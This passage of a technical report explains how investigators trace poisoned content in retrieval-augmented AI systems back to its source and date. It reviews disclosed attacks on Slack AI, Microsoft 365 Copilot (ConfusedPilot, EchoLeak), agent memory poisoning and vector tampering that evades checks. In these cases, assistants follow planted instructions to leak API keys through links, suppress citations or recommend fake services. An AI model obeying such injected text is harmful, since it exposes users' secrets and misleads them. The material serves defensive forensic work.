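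An operator that runs its own store can copy the data files before doing any maintenance. PostgreSQL, for example, keeps deleted row versions until a process called vacuum clears them. Reading them requires specialist tools and is impossible once the space has been reused.

### Why today's search may give a different top-K

Comparing a query with every stored vector is slow in a large index, so most vector stores use approximate nearest-neighbour search. One common method sorts the vectors into groups and searches only the groups closest to the query. The search misses a relevant chunk if it is in a neighbouring group that was not searched.

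The search method can change while the documents stay the same. Pinecone keeps up to 10,000 newly written vectors in memory and compares the query with all of them. It searches older vectors in slabs, using an algorithm that depends on the slab's size, and it can upgrade these algorithms without the customer doing anything. Pinecone may therefore use an exact search for a planted chunk on the day it arrives and an approximate search a month later.

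If the search missed the genuine invoice chunk on the day of the Harlow Freight incident, then with K = 2 the model received the planted chunk and the third-ranked chunk, and its prompt did not contain the correct number. If today's search finds the invoice chunk, an investigator who rebuilds the prompt from today's results will be testing a different prompt.

Rankings are also often close. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, measured the margin by which the correct passage beats its nearest competitor. If *θ_g* is the angle between the question and the correct passage, and *θ_c* the angle between the question and the competitor, the margin is

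$$m(q)=\theta_c-\theta_g$$

The median margin was 2.1° to 7.4° across five document collections and two embedding models. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, 5% of questions had margins below 0.6° with one model. A small change in the vectors can reverse rankings this close.

An investigator can separate search errors from real changes in the index by exporting the vectors and computing each one's exact similarity to the query. If the exact ranking puts the invoice chunk second but the logged top-K omits it, the approximate search is a plausible explanation. If the embedding model has changed since the incident, the investigator needs the old model to embed the query and a backup of the old vectors to compare it with.

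### The re-embedding test

Sometimes the store has a vector but not its text, and an investigator finds a possible original, such as an old version of the wiki page. The re-embedding test checks whether the two fit together:

1. Get the stored vector from the live index or a backup.
2. Embed the candidate text with the recorded model version, settings and preprocessing.
3. Measure the angle between the two vectors.
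4. Repeat this for several chunks whose text nobody has changed, to see how much error the system normally produces.
5. Repeat it for close variants of the candidate, such as the same page with the correct account number.

A close match shows that the stored vector came from the candidate or from very similar text. If the page with the correct account number and the page with the false one match about equally well, the test cannot show which number was in the index.

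Compression is a common reason for a poor match. To save space, many vector stores compress each vector into a shorter code, a process called quantisation. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured how far vectors that had not been tampered with moved when stored in different formats, across five collections and two models.

| Storage format | Largest angle between original and stored vector |
|---|---|
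| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° |
| 8-bit code per value | 0.35–0.56° |
| 4-bit code per value | 5.8–9.6° |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° |
| 1 bit per value | 41–47° |

Product quantisation cuts the vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. This can introduce an error of up to 40°, which makes the angle almost useless for testing whether a text is the chunk's original. In the Harlow Freight example, the employee's question is only 36.9° from the invoice chunk, so it would pass as that chunk's original text.

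The same model can also produce different vectors for the same text, depending on how it is run. Running a model at full precision on two kinds of processor changed the vectors by at most 0.04°, which rarely matters. Running a small model with 8-bit arithmetic changed them much more, with a median cosine similarity to the full-precision vector of 0.956, or about 17°, and a minimum of 0.898. The 8-bit vector for a given text also depended on which other texts were in the same batch. An investigator who embeds one chunk alone may therefore be unable to reproduce a vector that the application computed in a batch of 32.

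Preprocessing can matter as much as the model. The same 950 passages were embedded in two runs, one of which cut off the text at 512 tokens. The vectors agreed almost exactly for the 940 shorter passages and differed for the ten longer ones. If the application truncated its input, an edit beyond the cut-off would not have changed the vector. To reproduce the stored vectors, the investigator also needs the same tokeniser and the same method of combining and scaling the model's output.

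### Comparing codes instead of angles

For compressed stores, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend compressing the newly computed vector in the same way and comparing the codes. An 8-bit code for the value *v_j* can take the form

$$c_j=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{v_j-\ell_j}{s_j}\right)$$

where *ℓ_j* is the lowest value in the range and *s_j* the size of one step. Let the range start at −0.5 with steps of 0.004. A value of 0.1020001 gives code 151, and 0.1019999 gives code 150, so a tiny difference between processors can change a code by one. The method therefore accepts the neighbouring code if the investigator's own value lies very close to a boundary.

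With 8-bit codes, about 99% of vectors from the small model and 91% from a larger one, BGE-M3, matched exactly across different processors. With an allowance for borderline values, every honest vector matched on all three platforms tested.

The researchers also attacked a product-quantised index of 57,638 documents by altering one stored vector for each of 60 target questions. All 60 passed the angle test because its tolerance had to allow for ordinary compression errors. For a quarter of them, the attacker's document ranked first in the results. Comparing codes exposed all 60. The researchers work for a company that develops software in this area, and they have released their code and data.

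An investigator needs the stored codes and a trustworthy copy of the codebook, which a hosted service may not provide. The experiments tested altered vectors rather than small differences in wording, so they do not show how often two nearly identical pages would have the same codes.

### When the text and the vector disagree

A chunk's stored text may not show why the application retrieved it. Someone with write access can attach a vector designed for a particular question to text that looks harmless. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried this on a small offline assistant, using 100 questions it could normally answer. They added an editorial note that the requested information was unavailable and gave the note a vector that moved it closer to each question.

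When the system accepted vectors up to 25.3° from the recomputed one, a limit that suits 8-bit arithmetic, the note reached the prompt for 94% of questions. Correct answers fell from 75% to 39%, and refusals rose from 13% to 50%. With a limit of about 2.6°, the note reached the prompt for 2% of questions.

Other attacks are still possible under the stricter limit. An attacker who alters the vector of the nearest competing chunk can make it rank first whenever the permitted angle is larger than the margin. At 2.6°, this was possible for 17% or 25%, depending on the model, of the SQuAD questions whose correct passage normally ranked first.

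Investigators can check whether a chunk's stored vector still matches its text by recomputing the similarity between the question and the present text. If the log gives the planted chunk a score of 0.96 and the recomputed score is 0.30, somebody has probably changed the text or the vector without updating the other. The change may be innocent, for instance if an administrator corrected the text without embedding it again. Checking an entire store is often practical. The small model embedded all 57,638 documents in 277 seconds on a laptop's processor.

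### Recovering text from a vector

If no copy of the text survives, an investigator may be able to reconstruct some of it from a surviving vector. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis cite earlier research in which text could be largely reconstructed from embeddings. To check a reconstruction, the investigator can embed it and compare the result with the stored vector.

Reconstructed names and numbers need particular caution, because account numbers that differ by one digit may produce almost the same vector. For example, a reconstruction might suggest that a deleted chunk contained new bank details for Harlow Freight. Investigators could use that to guide a search of emails and page histories, but not to establish which account the page gave. Heavy compression discards much of the information needed for reconstruction, so a backup with uncompressed vectors is the best starting point. Since vectors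 can reveal confidential text, investigators should protect copies of them as carefully as they protect the documents.

### Signed embeddings

An operator can prepare for an investigation by signing each embedding when the application creates it. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. Wanger's VectorPin signs a small record containing:

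- a hash of the source text
- a hash of the vector's exact values
- the model's name
- the vector's length and number format
- the time of signing

Wanger recommends that the embedding service sign this record before it writes the vector to the store. The application can check the signature each time it retrieves a chunk, and an hourly or nightly audit can compare the hashes with the stored text and vector. The software distinguishes between a changed vector, a changed text, an unexpected model and an unknown key.

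The text hash is more precise than the re-embedding test because it would not match an old copy of the Harlow Freight page that differed by one digit in the account number. The vector hash is equally strict, so an unaltered vector would look altered if the store returned only a compressed approximation of it.

VectorPin keeps the signed record in the chunk's metadata, so overwriting or deleting the chunk can remove the record too. An operator that wants the record as evidence needs a second copy elsewhere. Someone can also copy a text, its vector and its signed record into another collection, where they will still pass the checks unless the record includes the optional identifiers for the chunk and its collection.

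Signing and checking vectors takes little time. On a laptop, ThirdKey's *VectorPin* takes 35 microseconds to sign a vector of 3,072 numbers and 42 to 79 microseconds to check one fully, depending on the programming language. A million full checks would take 42 to 79 seconds, plus the time to read the data. These are the developer's own figures for an alpha release. ThirdKey has since introduced a second version of the format, which needs a separate checker for older signatures.

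A false document can carry a valid signature. When the connector fetches the planted wiki page, the embedding service processes the false account number correctly and signs the result, so every later check succeeds. A dishonest signer can also sign a vector that does not match its text, which only re-embedding would reveal. But if the signing key and the service are trustworthy, a valid signature on the planted chunk makes later tampering in the vector store unlikely. The false number was probably already in the text when the service embedded it, so the investigator can concentrate on the wiki page and how it reached the knowledge base.

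## Tracing a chunk back to its source and date of entry

An investigator who has found the responsible chunk still needs to know where it came from, when it entered and whose account supplied it. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that the basic RAG design has no way to track who wrote a document, which version the application used or whether someone changed it after ingestion. Operators have to add this tracking in a separate layer. Natanzi and Tang list RAG that preserves provenance among the field's open problems.

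### From chunk to contributor

The investigator works backwards through five links, each of which depends on an identifier that the software should have kept.

| Link | Identifier that should carry over | How it usually gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk to stored document | Document identifier, and the chunk's start and end positions | Splitting the document again changes the chunk numbers |
| Stored document to ingestion job | Number of the job that processed it | Bulk re-indexing puts a new job number on every document |
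| Ingestion job to connector or crawler | Connector's name and the address it fetched | Someone loads files with a script, outside any connector |
| Connector to source version | Revision number, or a hash of the original file | Format conversion keeps only a file name or web address, which leads to the current version |
| Source version to account | Contributor's account in the source system | The connector records its own service account, or software merges several people's text |

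Suppose the false Harlow Freight account number is in chunk 2 of a wiki page, and that chunk covers tokens 129 to 256. If the operator later doubles the chunk size to 256 tokens, chunk 2 will cover tokens 257 to 512, and an old log entry for "wiki-4417-chunk-2" will lead to the wrong passage. An entry that also records the chunk's start and end positions will still lead to the right passage, provided someone has kept the version of the page that was indexed at the time.

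A chunk can be hard to trace when its source exists in several versions. The test collection in *VersionRAG* (2025) includes 13 files documenting one part of the Node.js programming system, from version 11.15.0 to 23.11.0. Standard retrieval does not distinguish between versions. If the metadata contains only a title, an investigator may be unable to tell which of the 13 files a chunk came from.

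*ReqGenX* (2026), a system for processing software requirements, keeps a fairly careful chain back to the source. It stores a document identifier, source file, section label, section identifier and section title with each chunk, and gives each text it generates an identifier that leads back to the document. None of the five chunk fields records the file's revision or who contributed it, and the developers do not claim complete traceability.

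Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* describes an open-source support chatbot that lost several identifiers. Ask Astro's ingestion code joined each GitHub issue, a public discussion of a fault or request, with all its comments into one text. It stored the issue's web address but no value in the "sha" field, which usually holds a hash or version identifier. The text's heading gave only the opening post's date and user name. If someone added a false comment two years later, an investigator would have to go back to GitHub to find out who posted it and when.

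Names in the text were useless for identifying authors, because a commenter could imitate the heading format and forge a whole thread, including posts that appeared to come from the vendor's staff. The developers have since fixed this bug. Author names should always come from the source platform's records.

The source may also have disappeared. In another scenario from Trail of Bits, an attacker posts a discussion just before a scheduled ingestion run and deletes it afterwards. Forum moderators may never see it, but a copy stays in the knowledge base because Ask Astro had no process for removing text after its source was deleted. A deletion soon after a run is suspicious, though people also delete posts for ordinary reasons.

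### Five dates that records confuse

A metadata field called "date" could mean any of the following. The times are for the Harlow Freight page.

| Date | Event | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authored | Someone wrote the false number | 3 March, 16:40 | Authors can sometimes enter any date they like |
| Last modified | Someone last changed the page | 20 March, 11:05 | Correcting a typo elsewhere on the page changes it |
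| Fetched | The connector downloaded that version | 3 March, 23:00 | Some connectors overwrite it on every run |
| Embedded | The embedding model processed the chunk | 4 March, 00:10 | Changing the embedding model resets it |
| Written | The record entered the vector store | 4 March, 00:15 | Re-indexing resets it |

An investigator who counted dwell time from the last-modified date instead of the written date would miss everyone who received the false number between 4 and 20 March. Ask Astro's dates can make the dwell time too long, because a late comment takes the date of a much older post.

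If the operator re-indexed the whole wiki on 15 March, every chunk's embedded and written dates would both be 15 March. Thousands of records with nearly the same date suggest a re-index, and investigators then need other evidence to find the original date.

### Bracketing the date of entry

Backups limit the date of entry to the interval between two of them, and logged retrievals can narrow it further. Let *A* be the time of the last snapshot of the index that lacks the text, *S* the time of the first snapshot that contains it, and *R* the first logged retrieval. The entry time *t* satisfies

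$$A < t \le \min(S,\,R)$$

The Harlow Freight snapshots are from 02:00 on 1 March and 02:00 on 8 March, so the chunk entered the index during that week. A log shows that another employee's query retrieved the chunk at 09:12 on 5 March, which narrows the window to just over four days. The wiki's history shows that someone saved the false number at 16:40 on 3 March. The connector could not have fetched it before then, so about 40 hours remain. The connector ran twice in that time, at 23:00 on 3 March and 23:00 on 4 March. The written date in the metadata fits the first run, and the job log should confirm it.

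Investigators must search the snapshots for the text rather than its page identifier, since wiki page 4417 may have been in them for years with the correct account number.

Forensic specialists call this method event time bounding, according to Dreier, Vanini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond timestamps*. It depends on accurate clocks, which Willassen, in *Hypothesis-Based Investigation of Digital Timestamps*, tests by using the fact that a cause must come before its effect. If *τ* is a recorded time and *d* is how far the clock was ahead of the true time, then for a cause 1 and an effect 2

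$$\tau_1-d_1\le\tau_2-d_2$$

Suppose the wiki's record gives 23:04 for an edit that the connector fetched at 23:00. If the wiki's clock was ten minutes fast and the connector's was right, the edit happened at 22:54, before the fetch. If both clocks were right, one of the records is wrong. A clock can pass the test and still be wrong, because the test only shows that these records do not contradict it. Dreier and colleagues add that forensic tools usually measure a clock's error once, when the investigator copies the data, and apply that error to the whole timeline, even though it may have been different earlier.

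Sequence numbers can expose a false date. If wiki revisions 811 and 813 are both dated 3 March and revision 812 is dated January, someone probably altered the date or the clock was wrong. People who change timestamps often overlook the numbering. When sources conflict, an investigator should give more weight to those the suspect could not easily have changed. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (2024) proposes a system for scoring how well sources resist tampering.

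### Content hashes and near-duplicates

An investigator can use a hash to find an exact copy of a text under any identifier. Real hashes are long, but a toy version shows how they behave. It starts at zero and, for each character, multiplies the total by 31, adds the character's standard numeric code and keeps the last three digits.

| Text | Toy hash | Toy hash after reducing repeated spaces to one |
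|---|---|---|
| "pay 4471" | 290 | 290 |
| The same text with two spaces | 922 | 290 |
| "pay 4472" | 291 | 291 |

An extra space makes no difference to a reader, but it changes the text's hash, which then no longer matches the hash of the original. Line breaks, file conversion and a different parser can all cause such changes. Standardising spaces before hashing prevents a mismatch caused by an extra space. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* describes a pipeline that also standardises equivalent Unicode characters and removes zero-width ones before indexing, so a hash of the indexed text may not match a hash of the original page. Operators should keep hashes of both the raw and the standardised text, since the removed characters may be part of the attack.

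Standardising does not help if someone has changed a word. Near-duplicate matching breaks each text into short overlapping sequences of words and measures how many they share. If *X* and *Y* are the two sets of sequences, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|}$$

"Harlow Freight now uses account 4471 for all invoices" has nine words and seven three-word sequences. Changing "all" to "its" alters two of those sequences. The two versions have nine distinct sequences between them and share five, so their Jaccard similarity *J* is 5/9, or about 0.56.

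On a long page, a small change barely affects the similarity score, even if the change is crucial. If a 200-word page has no repeated three-word sequences, replacing one word in the middle usually alters three of its 198 sequences, which gives a similarity of 195/201, or 0.97. Pages with the correct and false account numbers for Harlow Freight would look almost identical. Near-duplicate matching finds candidates, and a word-by-word comparison then shows which one contains the false number.

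An investigator looking for a chunk inside a whole document should measure the share of the chunk's sequences that appear in the document. Jaccard similarity would be low even if the document contained the whole chunk, because the document is longer. The share can also match old chunks to their source after re-splitting.

### Text that the parser sees and people do not

A reviewer may have approved a file whose page looked harmless. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists common ways to hide text in PDF and HTML files, including making it white, tiny or fully transparent, or placing it outside the visible page. An attacker can also mislead a reviewer without hidden text, because a PDF stores the shapes that appear on the page separately from the characters that software should extract, and the two can differ.

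Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to make the text a parser extracts from a PDF differ from the visible page. In one example, the page displays "SAFE" but some parsers return "FRAUD". Results varied widely across the 16 PDF-processing programs they tested. Adobe Acrobat returned mismatched text in nine of the 25 cases, and Pdfium in 22. Each of the seven commercial AI services they tested was affected by at least 12 of the methods. When they removed the mismatch and repeated the tests, none of 1,260 runs produced the attacker's claim.

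The investigator needs the original file, the extracted text, and the parser's name and version. The extracted text shows what the application stored but not what the reviewer saw. The original file alone is not enough, because an upgraded parser may extract harmless text from it instead of the planted passage. If nobody knows which parser a service used, Liu and Ming's test files can help identify it, because different parsers extract characteristically different text from them.

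Office files have similar problems. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examined ten widely used parsers and found 19 places in Office files where at least one parser reads text that people cannot see, and 12 where at least one drops text that people can see. A spreadsheet cell can also store 1,000,000 but display $1,000 because its format shows amounts in thousands. This formatting alone misled all four chat assistants and three of the four coding agents that Li tested, in at least nine of ten trials each. An investigator who opened the spreadsheet in Excel would see the smaller number and might conclude that the model had invented the larger one.

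A mismatch does not prove an attack, because every such feature of Office files has legitimate uses, according to *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026). For example, a hidden sheet may hold a lookup table, and a text description may accompany an image. Five of the more common features, including hidden columns and image descriptions, had base rates of 2.75 to 16.5%. An investigator has to read the hidden content and consider why it is there.

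### Summaries and agent memories

The application itself generates some of the stored text. Suppose a nightly job condenses the company's supplier pages into one list of payment details. The list contains the false Harlow Freight number, but its metadata records the summarising job as the source and the latest run as the date. An investigator who follows that metadata will reach the company's own software instead of the wiki page. Like a cached answer, the list keeps the false number even if an administrator deletes the wiki page.

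An agent's long-term memory, where it keeps notes for later tasks, has the same weakness, and researchers have exploited it in memory-poisoning demonstrations. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory store that records which agent wrote each note in a "created by" field and keeps a dated list of later changes. An investigator can use the field to find everything one agent wrote, but still has to find out which page the agent was reading.

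*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that each memory also record its supporting evidence and how the agent transformed it, for example by summarising. The record should show whether the memory is a direct observation, an extracted fact, an inference or a revision. *MemLineage* (2026) describes software that links each memory to the entries it was derived from, so an investigator can trace it back through several summaries to an outside source. The software also blocks sensitive actions when the context behind them depends too strongly on untrusted external text.

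An agent's list of sources may be incomplete. The audit method in *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) checks each memory first against its cited passages alone, then against those passages plus up to 12 more from a keyword search of the agent's earlier interactions. The method excludes anything from after the agent wrote the memory. It also does not count earlier memories as independent evidence, since they may repeat the same original claim.

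An investigator can use the same method when a memory's sources are missing. A passage found this way could have produced the memory, but the agent may have used a different one. The trace of the request that wrote the memory is better evidence because it shows which text the model received. Without that trace, it is best to start with a detail that usually survives rewording, such as an account number.

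### Pages fetched live from the web

An assistant that searches the web during a request has no ingestion job or stored index of its own, so the operator may have only the request's trace. The retrieved page may also have changed since the request.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech studied deep-research agents in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). These agents split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents and found that 17 to 23% of the retrieved URLs were on sites where the public can add text, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The same pages often came up for differently worded questions, and one page appeared for 16 questions.

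The researchers then simulated an attacker who adds about 13 words to one frequently retrieved page to promote an invented product or business. To avoid putting false information online, they inserted the words into the search results before the agent received them. In one test, the false text recommended a non-existent Mexican restaurant in Austin, and the agent's report recommended it too, citing the Reddit page.

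| Agent | Runs that received the false text | Reports that cited the page | Reports that named the invented product or business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% |

Reports named the invented product or business only when the agent had received the false text. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, an older model, so the rates may differ for current models. Many reports cited the poisoned page without repeating its claim, so a citation to a suspect page does not show that the attack worked.

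The false text was in the short excerpt that a search engine shows with each result, not on the full page. Reddit blocks the simple page requests these agents make, so they normally receive only the excerpt, which is about 25 words long. Even an exact copy of the page may therefore differ from what the model received. In a separate test with whole Reddit threads, the false text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but they still repeated it in their reports in 30 to 53% of the runs where they received it.

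Search engines take time to index new or edited posts, so an excerpt can contain a comment that its author has already deleted. The date of entry is effectively the date the search engine began returning the text. The operator usually cannot see that date, but an investigator can place it between the time of posting and the first logged retrieval. The Cornell Tech researchers did not measure how search results change over time or how long such posts survive moderation.

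The researchers had even less information about commercial agents. They could see which pages OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research cited, but not which ones the agents retrieved. About 12% of Gemini's citations were to sites with public contributions, compared with 0.4% of OpenAI's. This gap may reflect differences in citation policy as well as in searches.

An operator that wants to investigate incidents should save the exact text that each search returns, along with its URL, the retrieval time and a hash. Otherwise, investigators have to rely on page histories, web archives and the platform's records. Wikipedia keeps a public history of edits, and the researchers fetched full Reddit threads from an independent archive, but neither source would show which excerpt a search engine returned on a particular day.

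### From an account to a person

The trace usually ends at an account name, which identifies the credential someone used to add the text, such as a password or API key. If the account is "wiki-connector", it belongs to software, and the investigator needs the wiki's own history to find the human contributor. If it belongs to an employee, a thief may have used the password, or a colleague may have used the employee's unlocked computer. Sign-in times, device records and interviews can help narrow down who added the text.

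One person can also control many accounts, like the attacker in Trail of Bits' scenario who stages a whole forum discussion, and some accounts belong to bots. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists digital signatures and document metadata among its validation methods, but neither proves who wrote a document. A signature shows that someone had access to a key, and the author field in an office file may name whoever made the original template.

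Identifying the person who added a document does not establish intent. An employee who uploaded a split-view PDF may have read the visible page carefully and found nothing wrong. Someone who copied a false account number from a fraudulent email may have believed it was correct. Hidden text, several near-identical pages from new accounts, and a deletion just after an ingestion run make deliberate poisoning more likely, especially in combination, but each can have an innocent explanation.

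Someone who plants a deliberate falsehood may not have been targeting the application. The Cornell Tech researchers mention a Chinese Wikipedia editor who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, which went undetected for more than a decade until 2022. If a chatbot drew on these articles and gave false answers, an investigator could trace the answers to one account and show that its owner had invented the facts, but this would not show that the editor had set out to poison a chatbot.

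## What disclosed cases in deployed products reveal

Researchers ran most of the tests described so far on systems they had built or set up themselves. Public cases from deployed products show which records people outside the laboratory would have. Security researchers attacked Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot to show that planted text could control them. Microsoft found real companies trying to alter what assistants remember, and the think tank Demos inferred manipulation from chatbots' answers. None of the public accounts discussed here traces a real incident from a user's complaint to a planted document using the operator's own logs.

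### Slack AI

Slack AI answers questions from the messages in a company's Slack workspace. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor reported to Slack on 14 August 2024. The attacker needed an account in the workspace. They created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there about API keys, which are passwords that software uses. Slack AI searched every public channel, including those the person asking had never joined.

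The attack took effect when an employee asked Slack AI for an API key they had saved in a private channel. The search returned both the private note and the attacker's message. Slack AI then followed the attacker's instruction and displayed a false error message with a link. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker.

The answer cited only the employee's private channel. The attacker's message wasn't on the first page of ordinary search results either, so the employee had little chance of finding it. In a second demonstration, a request to summarise a colleague's messages produced a phishing link, and the citation led to the attacker's channel. An investigator with only the answer and its citation could therefore have missed the planted message in the first case and found it in the second. A list of the retrieved messages would have revealed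 it in both. Browser history might also have shown when the employee clicked the link.

In its first response, on 19 August, Slack relied on a citation to call the evidence insufficient. It said the information in one video had been posted to a public channel, "as shown in the reference". PromptArmor says the key was in a private channel. The assembled prompt would have settled the disagreement by showing which message contained the key.

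Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published its findings, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. PromptArmor does not say whether anyone had used the attack against real users. When Slack announced the patch, it said it had no evidence so far of unauthorised access to customer data.

Slack AI also began including uploaded files on 14 August. PromptArmor had finished testing by then but thought a PDF with hidden instructions would probably work too. If an employee uploaded one in good faith, Slack would record the employee as the uploader, and the attacker might have no account in the workspace.

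### ConfusedPilot and deleted documents

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested Copilot for Microsoft 365 with documents stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. The attacker is an employee who can share a document with colleagues. In the main example, a saleswoman called Eve writes a false report that jacket sales have fallen, and the sales director asks Copilot about jacket sales.

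Copilot presented both Eve's report and the genuine one, with links, so the false figures alone deceived no one. When Eve's report also claimed to override all other documents, Copilot left out the genuine report. A further instruction not to cite the document removed the link. The director might then assume the answer came from the model's general knowledge, so a missing citation is no reason to rule out a document.

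The sample answers in the paper say that sales fell, as Eve's report does, but their dollar amounts match the genuine report. This may be a copying error by the researchers. If Copilot instead combined the two documents, an investigator looking for one text that contained the whole answer would not find it.

The false report took time to have an effect. With one false document and 100 genuine ones on the subject, Copilot's answer changed after 74 seconds. With five false documents and 500 genuine ones, it changed after 336 seconds.

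The effect also persisted after deletion. The researchers removed either the whole document or just the relevant text, then kept asking the same question until the answer changed. They tested both false information and real confidential information.

| What the researchers removed | How long answers still used it | How long Copilot could still write a new document from it |
|---|---|---|
| False text, leaving the document in place | 74 seconds | 39 seconds |
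| The whole false document | 42 seconds | It could not |
| Confidential text, leaving the document in place | 183 seconds | 143 seconds |
| The whole confidential document | 164 seconds | It could not |

If someone deletes the false Harlow Freight page at 10:00:00 and an employee asks for the account number at 10:00:30, Copilot could still use the deleted page. An investigator comparing the two times might rule out the page because it no longer existed. These delays come from one product in 2024 and a test collection of a few hundred documents. An operator can measure its own delay by adding a harmless invented fact, deleting it and repeating a question about it.

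While Copilot was still using the cached copy of the deleted file, its citation led to a page that no longer existed. RoyChowdhury and colleagues conclude that the user could not identify the attacker from the dead link. An administrator might have a better chance of doing so if the deleted file or its access records survive. The false claim can also last much longer than the cached copy if someone has already put Copilot's answer into another document.

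The paper reports no use by real attackers and no fix from Microsoft. It suggests screening retrieved documents for instructions, but warns that even accurate detectors miss some.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit without an account in the victim's organisation. According to Willison (2025), the security research group Aim Labs reported it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how one crafted email could make Copilot send private data to an outsider. Willison considers this a familiar type of attack, in which planted instructions make an assistant look up private information and put it in the address of a link.

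Press reports called EchoLeak, an email attack on Copilot, "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open or download anything. But a retrieval system adds an email to the prompt only in response to a request. An investigator would look for the first request in which Copilot accessed the malicious email, then check the answer for links to unfamiliar sites.

Email is easier to date than most planted text because mail servers record when each message arrives. They also record the sender's address, although an attacker can use a false or stolen one. The warning flag in Copilot's audit log might have been less useful. Reddy and Gujral say the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions. If the flag depends on that classifier, it would not have marked the email as suspicious.

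Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft runs the servers, so it was better placed than anyone to check, but a search of old requests can find only what the surviving logs recorded.

Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. Customers were protected without having to install an update, but the fix also limited what they could test later. If a customer found a suspicious email in June and replayed the request, a harmless answer would not have shown what Copilot did with that email in April.

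### Attempts to change assistants' memories

Some companies have tried to plant text in assistants' long-term memories, according to Microsoft (2026). They put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites or sent similar links by email. Each one opened an assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize a page and also to remember the company as a trusted source.

Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. These were real businesses in fields including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Free software for making the buttons was already available. The 50 prompts are confirmed attempts, but Microsoft does not report how many people clicked them, how many memories changed or how many later answers were affected. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could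 no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour.

This route could mislead an investigator because the planted instruction enters the assistant as the user's own message. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks a summary button and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud computing suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends the company named in its memory. An investigator who traced the comparison request might find the memory but not the click. Tracing the earlier summary request would make it look as if the finance chief had typed the instruction.

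Microsoft has published searches for these links in emails, Teams messages and records of clicks. They match links to well-known assistants if the prompt in the link contains words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". The sample searches cover one week, and administrators can extend them to 30 days. An organisation that learns of a suspicious recommendation 40 days after the click would need another source, such as browser history or older web proxy logs. These can also reveal clicks made on ordinary websites, which do not appear in email records.

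A match shows that a person received or clicked a link, depending on the search. Only the assistant's list of saved memories can show that it stored the claim. Microsoft advises users to delete suspicious memories, but an investigator should first copy the exact wording and any date, and can then ask the assistant the same question with and without that memory.

### Forcepoint's demonstration

A planted web page could have the same effect without the user clicking a special link. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, by Faizan at the security company Forcepoint, describes a travel assistant that reads a page about bad weather. The page contains a hidden instruction to remember "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking service. A month later, the user asks for help with a cancelled flight, and the assistant recommends the false service.

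Forcepoint's code is a simplified simulation with no language model. It searches the page for fixed phrases, saves what it finds in a file and inserts the saved words into a prewritten reply. The "vulnerable" version repeats the false advice because Faizan wrote it to trust every saved memory. The simulation shows how text read once could shape a later answer, but not how often a real assistant would save or use such text.

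TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* says researchers had already demonstrated memory poisoning on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Forcepoint's post contains no test of any of them. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* separately shows researchers poisoning the memory of an agent on Amazon Bedrock, a live service. This was also a demonstration, not an attack on a customer.

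Faizan proposes storing each memory with its source address, its creation date and whether the user confirmed it. An investigator could then trace the false travel advice directly to the page it came from. The simulation, however, records the source only as "external_html", without an address or a date, so an investigator would know that the advice came from a web page but not which one.

### What outsiders can infer from answers

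Researchers at Demos studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. According to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles, wrote prompts about them in English, French and German, and gave the prompts to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. They had no access to the chatbots' logs.

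*AI Manipulation*, by the study's lead author (Miller, 2026), reports that the study collected 3,000 responses, an average of four for each combination of claim, language and model. In 16.6% of them, or about 500, the model endorsed a claim or treated the foundation's material as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without warning the user about the source. About 52% rejected or debunked the false claims in some way.

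An answer that cites one of the foundation's articles shows that the system can produce that citation, but not which text was in the prompt or whether the model would have made the same claim without it. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical blog post about the study, objects that the models may have learned the claims in training and that the researchers did not test this. Outsiders can partly test it by asking each question many times with web search on and with it off. If the claim appears only with search on, a retrieved page is a much better explanation than training.

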